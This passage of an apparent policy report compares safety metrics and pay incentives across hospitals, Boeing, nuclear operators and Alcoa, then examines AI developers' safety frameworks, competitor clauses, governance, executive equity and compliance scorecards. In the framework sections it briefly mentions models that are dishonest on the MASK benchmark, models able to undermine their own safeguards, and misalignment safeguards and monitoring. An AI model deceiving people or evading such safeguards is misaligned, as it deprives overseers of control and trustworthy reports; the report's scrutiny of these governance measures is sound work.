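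The hospital did have one relevant safety metric. A comparison published in 2007 showed that more of its patients were dying than their ages and illnesses would predict. The hospital's leaders focused on whether clerks had recorded diagnoses wrongly, which was a possible explanation, and did not do enough to find out whether care was poor. A metric does little good if the people who would be embarrassed by a bad result also decide how to interpret it. Francis recommended fundamental standards that every hospital would have to meet, with criminal liability where a breach killed or seriously harmed a patient. Such standards are trade-off rules, because a hospital cannot justify falling below them to meet a budget or a waiting-time target.

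### Boeing before and after its new bonus plan

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), written by its Democratic staff, found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to keep costs down and meet its schedule.

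Boeing wanted airlines to be able to buy the MAX without sending pilots to a simulator. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed simulator training. This put an exact price on requiring the training but not on the training's benefit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did certification work on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported undue pressure.

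On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it. They left no record of the work, so no inspector knew to check it. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025) blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers well enough to follow its own procedure for removing parts. Factory workers also told investigators they felt pressure to work too fast.

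Boeing's annual bonus plan already included safety and quality, but financial results counted for 75 percent of it. In March 2024 the company raised the weight of safety and quality to 60 percent for employees of its commercial aircraft business. The new weight is far above those at BP and Transocean. But senior executives received most of their pay in long-term awards, many of them in shares, so faster production could still make them richer.

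Nobody outside Boeing can tell how much the new bonus plan helped. The company's defence and services businesses kept the old weights and might have provided a useful comparison, but the plan was not the only change after the panel blew out. The FAA stopped Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to its factories, and Boeing retrained workers and hired a new chief executive. In autumn 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of its own safety certificates and raised the production limit to 42 a month, which suggests that inspectors were more satisfied with its work. The production limit may have contributed more to that improvement than the bonus did, because it removed the reward for rushing.

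### Plant ratings and injury reports

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of engineers, many of them from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years, then rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the heads of poorly rated plants have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings when setting premiums.

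Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of INPO's influence to this pressure from peers. Nuclear companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry, so each had a reason to care about the others' safety. Rees also argues that INPO depended on the government regulator. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote to the company's board, severely criticizing the company, and both the chairman and the president left.

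Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO was not the only cause, since regulation tightened over the same period and plants that ran without interruption also earned more. That financial incentive makes safety commitments easier to keep in nuclear power than in an industry where safety delays revenue. Executives faced consequences mainly through reputation, insurance costs and, at Peach Bottom, the loss of their jobs. Pay was not INPO's main tool, but some companies have rewarded executives for similar measures. The Californian utility PG&E, for example, used an index of nuclear safety and reliability in its annual bonus.

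INPO's ratings can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. In its analysis, the owner blamed a focus on production. Sharing ratings with insurers and rival executives did not ensure that anyone inspected the steel under the acid deposits.

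The aluminium company Alcoa relied more on its chief executive, Paul O'Neill, who told investors when he took over in 1987 that his priority would be worker safety. Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012) describes a rule requiring business unit heads to report any injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent it from happening again. Managers who wanted promotion had to take the system seriously. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive after learning that managers at a Mexican plant had not told headquarters about fumes that had made workers ill.

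At Alcoa, injuries that cost employees time at work fell from 1.86 per 100 workers to about 0.2 by the end of O'Neill's time there. Familiar accounts do not attribute this to a safety bonus. O'Neill is said to have told finance staff that he would fire anyone who calculated how much safety saved, because workers might then think that saving money was the real aim. But promotion and dismissal are also personal rewards and penalties, so the Alcoa case does not show that safety can improve when managers have nothing at stake.

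Alcoa used much the same kind of metric that misled BP. It suited Alcoa better partly because it measured injuries to individual workers, which O'Neill wanted to prevent. Each recorded injury at Alcoa also led to an investigation, while BP's executives treated a low annual figure as proof that the refinery was safe. The evidence from Alcoa is weaker than that from the inquiries, though, since much of it comes from O'Neill and his admirers. Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, although by much less.

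### The limits of learning from disasters

Investigators look at companies that have had a disaster and rarely at similar companies that have not. Suppose 90 of 100 refineries pay bonuses for low injury rates. Even if the bonuses have no effect on explosions, about nine in ten refineries that explode will have paid them, and investigators could easily conclude each time that the bonus was a cause. The Baker Panel noted that BP was not the only company to rely on injury rates to judge process safety. It also said it could not tell whether BP was better or worse than other companies, because refiners did not report process safety in a comparable way and it had seen only BP's documents.

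The panel compared BP's five American refineries and found significant weaknesses at all of them, but workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, trusted their managers and could raise problems openly, which was not true at Texas City. The refineries had the same owner and shared many of its corporate targets, so the targets alone can't explain why their safety cultures differed. The targets may still have made each refinery more dangerous.

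Investigators also review the evidence knowing that an accident happened. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s found that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than other people did. A warning in a company's files looks decisive after an explosion, but the same files may contain many warnings about things that never happened. Some of the Texas City evidence is less open to this objection. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion said that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", and managers had seen the falling completion rate before the explosion.

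Agreement between the inquiries is weaker support than it seems. The Chemical Safety Board modelled its investigation on the Columbia inquiry and looked for causes in the organisation as well as in the equipment, so it is not surprising that both found organisational causes. The INPO and Alcoa examples have the opposite bias, because people write about them for having succeeded and write less about companies that copied their methods and saw no improvement.

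An inquiry would be more useful if it chose organisations by a warning sign rather than a scandal. After the Francis report on Mid Staffordshire, Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service in England, examined 14 hospital groups that had high death rates for two years running. Regulators placed 11 of them under special supervision. This suggests that Mid Staffordshire was not unique, but the review left out hospitals with low death rates, which had faced the same financial and waiting-time targets.

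## What AI developers' safety commitments and pay plans specify

Investigators learned what BP rewarded from its internal files, but outsiders studying an AI developer have to rely mainly on its safety framework, its corporate charter and what it publishes about pay. The largest developers' frameworks set thresholds of some kind and conditions for halting work. Some of those conditions stop applying when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is strongest, and none of the frameworks ties anyone's pay to following it.

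In the table, "absent" means the framework leaves a term out, and "not disclosed" means the developer has not identified the people who decide. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies may have revised them since.

| Developer and version | Capability thresholds | Trade-off rule | Who can stop a release | Pay link |
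|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In words, with numbers for automated research | Partial: must delay in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Absent |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | In words, with test scores that prompt a review | Conditions for halting release and development | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | In words | Conditions for halting release and development | A governance body, not disclosed which | Absent |
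| Meta, 2025 | In words | Conditions for halting release and development | A leadership team, members not disclosed | Absent |
| Microsoft, 2025 | In words, on four levels | Conditions for halting release and development | Executive officers or their delegates | Absent, but a separate bonus rewards security |
| xAI, 2025 | Numerical | Conditions for halting release; absent for development | Not disclosed | Absent |

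### Thresholds and goals

Most developers describe a danger in words and then judge for themselves whether a model has reached it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices "meaningful" help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI chooses scores on automated tests in advance, but a high score only prompts a closer look by its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which then reaches a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has a good reason to use judgment, since a model can do well on a fixed test without being dangerous. But judgment also lets managers explain away a bad result, as the leaders of Stafford Hospital did with their death rate.

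OpenAI fully tracks only dangers it can measure. It puts some others, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a separate group with less definite duties, because they either need more research or cause no direct harm by themselves. The dangers that are hardest to measure may therefore get the least protection, much as the multitask model predicts for employees' work.

A numerical threshold can be lenient even when anyone can check whether a developer has met it. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model's release only if the model was dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe.

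Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its most detailed threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as each of two baselines, with automation as a plausible cause. The first baseline is the fastest sustained progress ever made without much help from AI, and the second is the progress the company would expect without that help. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

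In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools kept progress at a ninefold gain when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold, because the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. Anthropic published this reasoning, as an honest revision requires, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Several of Anthropic's duties, including its commitments to delay, apply only after a model crosses it.

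Anthropic's experience with a stricter metric shows why a company might want looser ones. Its original policy required a full round of tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the deadline had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The metric created this multitask problem even though no bonus was attached to it.

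Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It expects publishing them to help with work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This resembles the rule that made mines' safety records visible to investors, except that Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress. By early April it had completed two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both were activities that are easy to finish and count. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

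Clear thresholds are of little use if people disagree about what must happen after a model crosses one. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Critics accused the company of omitting safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework's wording allows both readings, because the list of required safeguards has no such condition but the description of the risk beside it does.

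OpenAI had also not written its strictest standard. The 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for release. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the rule required while it had a valuable model that would have to meet it.

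### Competitor clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both have competitor clauses, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

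Neither commitment applies when a close rival is careless. In the hypothetical 1 March launch, the developer would not have to delay if the company planning to launch on 10 March had weak safeguards. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but it sets no test for when it would. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both commitments depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain about them. The Columbia engineers faced a similar burden when NASA required them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

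OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection, and only if relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions for relaxing safeguards, and it can easily stay ahead of a rival's safeguards if the rival has almost none. Under the framework, rivals' behaviour can also matter in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and these conditions do not apply to that judgement.

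Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt all its measures unless other companies adopted similar ones. Meta has no such explicit clause in the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, but it defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique.

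Anthropic defends its clause by arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic's previous policy required specific safeguards at each capability level and committed the company to pause without them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change, argues that earlier versions also let Anthropic withdraw key commitments if rivals made none, although readers could easily have missed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and can change its mind even then.

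The argument against a company pausing alone is weaker if its restraint reduces the overall risk, as it did in Gan's model. It also applies less to safeguards that would hardly slow a company down.

### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about risk and release. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it beforehand only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the danger.

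Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months instead of before each release. It must separately analyse any public model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Mowshowitz objects that this leaves no test that a model must pass before release.

Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results are safe. The company must show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. The Trust can order an external review, and Anthropic must obtain one for a model past the automated research threshold if the company has removed important information from the public report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Even a critical review does not oblige the company to stop.

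OpenAI's safety advisers only make recommendations, which company leaders can reject. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees those decisions. Advisers at either company can be sure that management has heard a warning, but management decides how to respond unless directors intervene.

### Public benefit law and its overseers

In Delaware, the interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance also include those of people the company materially affects. Directors meet this duty if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Either a three-week delay or a release on 1 March could meet it.

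The law does require something like a metric. At least every two years, the board must tell shareholders what objectives it has set for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well the company has done. But the board chooses the measures, and the law does not require an outside audit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public without one cannot use it to challenge a release they think is dangerous.

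A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, xAI became one in Nevada in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. xAI still described itself as a benefit corporation in court documents a year later.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence over who runs the company than over particular decisions. Its five members have no financial stake in the company and gain, in stages, the power to appoint and remove a majority of the board. Directors can replace the chief executive, so the Trust could eventually change who decides on releases. The company must also notify the Trust of actions that could significantly alter the business, but this requirement doesn't let the Trust block them. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. The threat of dismissing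 directors is credible if the Trust's members are willing to do it, but dismissal would be a drastic response to a single disputed launch.

OpenAI's structure is stricter on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained terms that give the Safety and Security Committee power to halt a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a trade-off rule because it ranks the two objectives, but directors still decide what the mission requires, and they could argue that it requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

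The Foundation also has money at stake. The Future of Life Institute puts the Foundation's holding in the business at about $130 billion in late 2025, and the Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. If delaying a release cut OpenAI's value by 4 percent, the Foundation would lose $5.2 billion on paper, about a fifth of that commitment. Its directors can't keep the money, but they may well care about the medical research it would fund.

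### What executives and staff earn from growth

The people who make these decisions often gain a great deal when their company grows. In 2026 Meta offered senior executives share options for the first time since its public listing in 2012. Mint reports that the first group of options unlocks if the share price reaches $1,116.08, 88 percent above the price at the time. The last unlocks at $3,727.12, more than six times the price at the time. All the options unlock by August 2030 even if the share price misses these targets, but they are worthless unless it is above the price at which executives can buy. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, receives none, though his fortune already consists largely of Meta shares.

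Options reward success more than they punish failure. An executive with an option to buy a share at $1,000 gains $500 if the share price is $1,500, and nothing if it is $900 or $300. A risky launch that could either double the share price or ruin the company would therefore look better to that executive than to an ordinary shareholder. None of the terms Mint describes depends on safety.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, pays its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mainly in shares. He received about $218 million of share awards in 2022. For more than half of that amount, the number of shares he would get depended on how Alphabet's returns to shareholders compared with those of other large American companies. A safety failure would reduce his pay only if investors reacted to it.

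Equity gives staff further down the company a similar incentive. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. For someone with that much equity, a launch that raised the company's value by 10 percent would be worth $150,000. Anthropic's employees also hold equity. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so they would personally gain less from a higher valuation. But a founder who wants to give as much as possible to charity still has a reason to want one.

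Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 made the company subject to US disclosure rules for companies that sell shares to the public, which require them to describe how they pay their top executives. Shareholders can therefore see whether a safety target affects those executives' pay, but not necessarily what the managers under them receive for meeting a launch date.

Listed companies that tie executive bonuses to AI mostly reward its use. For *AI in Incentive Plans*, the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 annual shareholder statements from 2026 and found 58 companies that included AI in executive incentives. The goals mainly concerned adoption, efficiency or business results, and about seven of the companies (12 percent) used an explicit AI metric. A few goals concerned governance, such as writing guidelines for using AI and managing its risks. Most of these companies use AI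 and do not develop advanced models, so the review is weak evidence about developers' pay, but it does show that companies can quickly add a new priority to a bonus plan.

Some companies have replaced social targets in their pay plans with AI targets. One industrial company replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with an AI adoption metric weighted at about 5 percent. According to Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric*, the clothing company Ralph Lauren planned a similar change, and three other companies had AI goals with weights of 10 to 20 percent, including the chip maker Qorvo, which wanted higher productivity.

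### Microsoft's bonus for security

Microsoft comes closest to combining all three missing terms, although its bonus concerns cybersecurity rather than dangerous AI capabilities. In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

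A month later, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to staff that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security", even if that meant delaying new features. Microsoft also announced that senior executives' pay would partly depend on progress towards its security plans. In August 2024 it told all employees that their performance reviews would include security, which could affect their pay and promotion.

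For executives, the formal pay link began in the financial year starting in July 2024. The board's pay committee decided a third of the individual-performance part of each executive's annual bonus by assessing their work on security. The committee used its own judgement rather than a fixed formula, which avoids rewarding a narrow count such as the number of flaws fixed but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether executives earned the money.

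Security's weight in the bonus was also small. If individual performance made up 30 percent of the bonus, security would account for 10 percent, the same weight safety had at BP's Texas City refinery. Nadella's bonus that year was about $9.5 million, so security would account for about $950,000 of his $96.5 million in total pay, which included about $84 million in share awards.

The clearest financial penalty came before the formula took effect. Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year ending in June 2024 because of the security failures, and it paid him a bonus of $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million because of his share awards. As at Transocean, the board used its discretion to cut the bonus but left a much larger reward for growth in place.

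It is difficult to tell whether the new terms made Microsoft more secure, because the company started a large security programme at the same time, under heavy pressure from its biggest customer, the US government. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software at hundreds of organisations, but one incident does not show that security had not improved. Security is also a relatively favourable case for a pay link, because customers care about it and can switch suppliers. They would be less supportive of a bonus for preventing rare harm to strangers.

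### The White House accord and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, have a separate internal team check them, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee ensure that the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two-page accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

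The terms that Infosecurity Magazine describes include no capability limit, no deadline for the auditor to start work and no penalty for breaking the promise. They specify who should check the controls but not what result would count as a failure. The board committee could help a safety team whose warnings managers ignore, but it has no stated deadline for fixing a problem, so a company could release a model in March and repair its safeguards in June.

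Public promises can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaches of published privacy policies as deceptive, and could try to do the same with broken safety promises. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

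OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for its legal obligations and said its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic uses separate documents where the law differs from its policy. A regulator might therefore find it easier to enforce the legal document than the stronger voluntary promise. A $1 million fine would also be small compared with the revenue from an early launch.

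### Proposals to supply the missing terms

One proposal is to reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety research. This is easier to audit than a promise to take safety seriously, and it would keep new products from taking computing power away from that research. How much it protects depends on whether the share is based on current or future computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If a company's total grows tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount is 2 percent of the new total.

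Companies could also meet the quota by changing what they count as safety. In 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. Monitoring therefore takes about 17 percent of the new total. A company with a 20 percent safety quota could count this monitoring toward it and do almost no other safety research. Defining what counts toward the quota would help, but much of the work that makes models obey instructions also makes them better products.

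Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, is to limit how capable models may become before companies demonstrate adequate safeguards. Companies would share these limits and could raise them as safety methods improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each piece of a text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Because the limits would also apply to rivals, careful companies would not lose their place in the market.

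OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because developers divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one developer divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 64, the second's is 8, the square root of 64. Dividing text the same way would remove this difference. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its own internal code, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

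Under deferred pay, executives would wait several years for part of their bonus and lose that part if a serious fault emerged. British regulators imposed similar rules on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. At an AI developer, deferred pay would address a problem seen at Texas City, where managers could move on before neglected equipment failed.

The amount of deferred pay would have to be large. Suppose extra testing reduces the chance of a serious fault within five years from 5 to 2 percent. A manager with $1 million of deferred pay at risk would gain $30,000 on average from the testing. If the testing delayed the launch and cost the manager a $100,000 bonus, the deferred pay would have to exceed about $3.3 million for the manager to come out ahead. Removing the launch bonus might be cheaper. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) argues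 that deferral rules can also backfire because employers respond by changing the rest of the pay package.

A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already given out. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover execut.ives' bonuses inflated by accounting errors. The bank Wells Fargo went further, taking back tens of millions of dollars from its former chief executive after staff under pressure from sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. Corrected accounts are a clear trigger for a clawback, and an AI developer would need a comparable one, such as an independent reviewer's finding that managers had skipped a required test. A trigger that depended on harm alone would punish managers for bad luck, might come too late, and would give them a strong reason to hide faults.

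The power to take back pay can also silence the people most likely to report a problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman apologised after journalists revealed the terms, and OpenAI dropped them. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. A safety clawback would need similar protection for employees. It would also be safer to have a committee whose members hold no shares decide whether to use it, rather than the managers whom those employees might report.

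## Scorecards of whether AI developers keep their commitments

Several research and campaign groups have tried to find out whether AI developers follow their written policies, mostly by searching the companies' public documents for evidence and scoring the results.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had all made. Seven companies signed on in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page document describing the commitments did not say what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the document. For example, they split the commitment to research societal risks into four indicators, one of which was whether the company protects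 children.

The researchers searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently judged every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each, and agreed on 76 percent, compared with about half expected by chance. The whole team settled their disagreements by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator, so a zero could mean either that it had not met the indicator or that it had not published the evidence.

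The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Someone who stole them could run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent for this commitment, with 11 companies scoring zero. In their detailed scores, however, the software company Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies at zero.

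Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, which amounts to a metric. Their scores allow a rough check of whether vague wording or high cost better predicts a low score. The table's ratings for wording and cost are this report's own, and eight commitments are too few for a firm conclusion. "Precise" means the wording names an action an outsider could recognise. Cost is rated for the least a company could do to satisfy the wording. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

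| Commitment | Average, all 16 companies | Average, six Forum members | Wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | Precise | Low |
| Report models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% | 81% | Precise | Low |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 75% | Vague | Low |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 83% | Vague | Low |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 67% | Precise | High |
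| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | Vague | Low |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | Precise | Low |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 44% | Precise | High |

Vague commitments score almost as high as precise ones, averaging 48 percent against 50. The difference between expensive and cheap commitments is larger. The two expensive ones average 29 percent and the six cheap ones 56 percent. This may partly be because some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect, but the six Forum members also score lower on the expensive commitments, averaging 56 percent against 77 on the cheap ones.

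The result depends on how one treats the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. Many companies generated neither and automatically received full marks. Without this commitment, the cheap ones average 48 percent, still well above the 29 percent for expensive ones. But if it counts as expensive, because it takes engineering work at companies that do generate images, the gap disappears. Cost also doesn't explain why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since doing so is cheap.

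The scoring method may also hide any harm done by vague wording. Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A comparison within one commitment avoids some of these problems. The companies promised to report several things about their models. All 16 reported what their models could do, information that helps sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations and only five reported the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. The same promise covered all three, so its wording explains little of the difference. Some companies that reported no test results may have had none, but then they probably hadn't done the testing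 they had promised.

Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required published evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google, for example, had made safety assessments part of its pre-launch process. Of the 30 indicators, this one comes closest to the decision rights that economists suggest for work that is hard to measure.

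### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. For its summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered, stopping on 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

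| Company | Overall grade, Winter 2025 | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
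| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Thirty-five of the indicators also appeared in the winter edition. The two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If they lowered a company's grade in that domain by a full point, its overall score would fall by 0.17. A drop that small could explain OpenAI's lower grade, because OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. One passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large for the new indicators to explain easily. However, xAI did not answer the survey for the first time, so it may have disclosed less without becoming less safe.

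The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had added competitor clauses. A pause is perhaps the most expensive commitment a developer can make, so the weakening fits the pattern in the White House scores. Competition could explain it as well as missing incentives could, because the four companies are racing one another and none of their frameworks links pay to keeping the pledge.

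The institute also reports that safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. But xAI received a D despite the numerical thresholds in its 2025 framework, while Anthropic, whose thresholds were mostly in words, received a B−. The reviewers objected that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because nothing in its procedures connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

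Some indicators reflect the institute's aims as a campaign group. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

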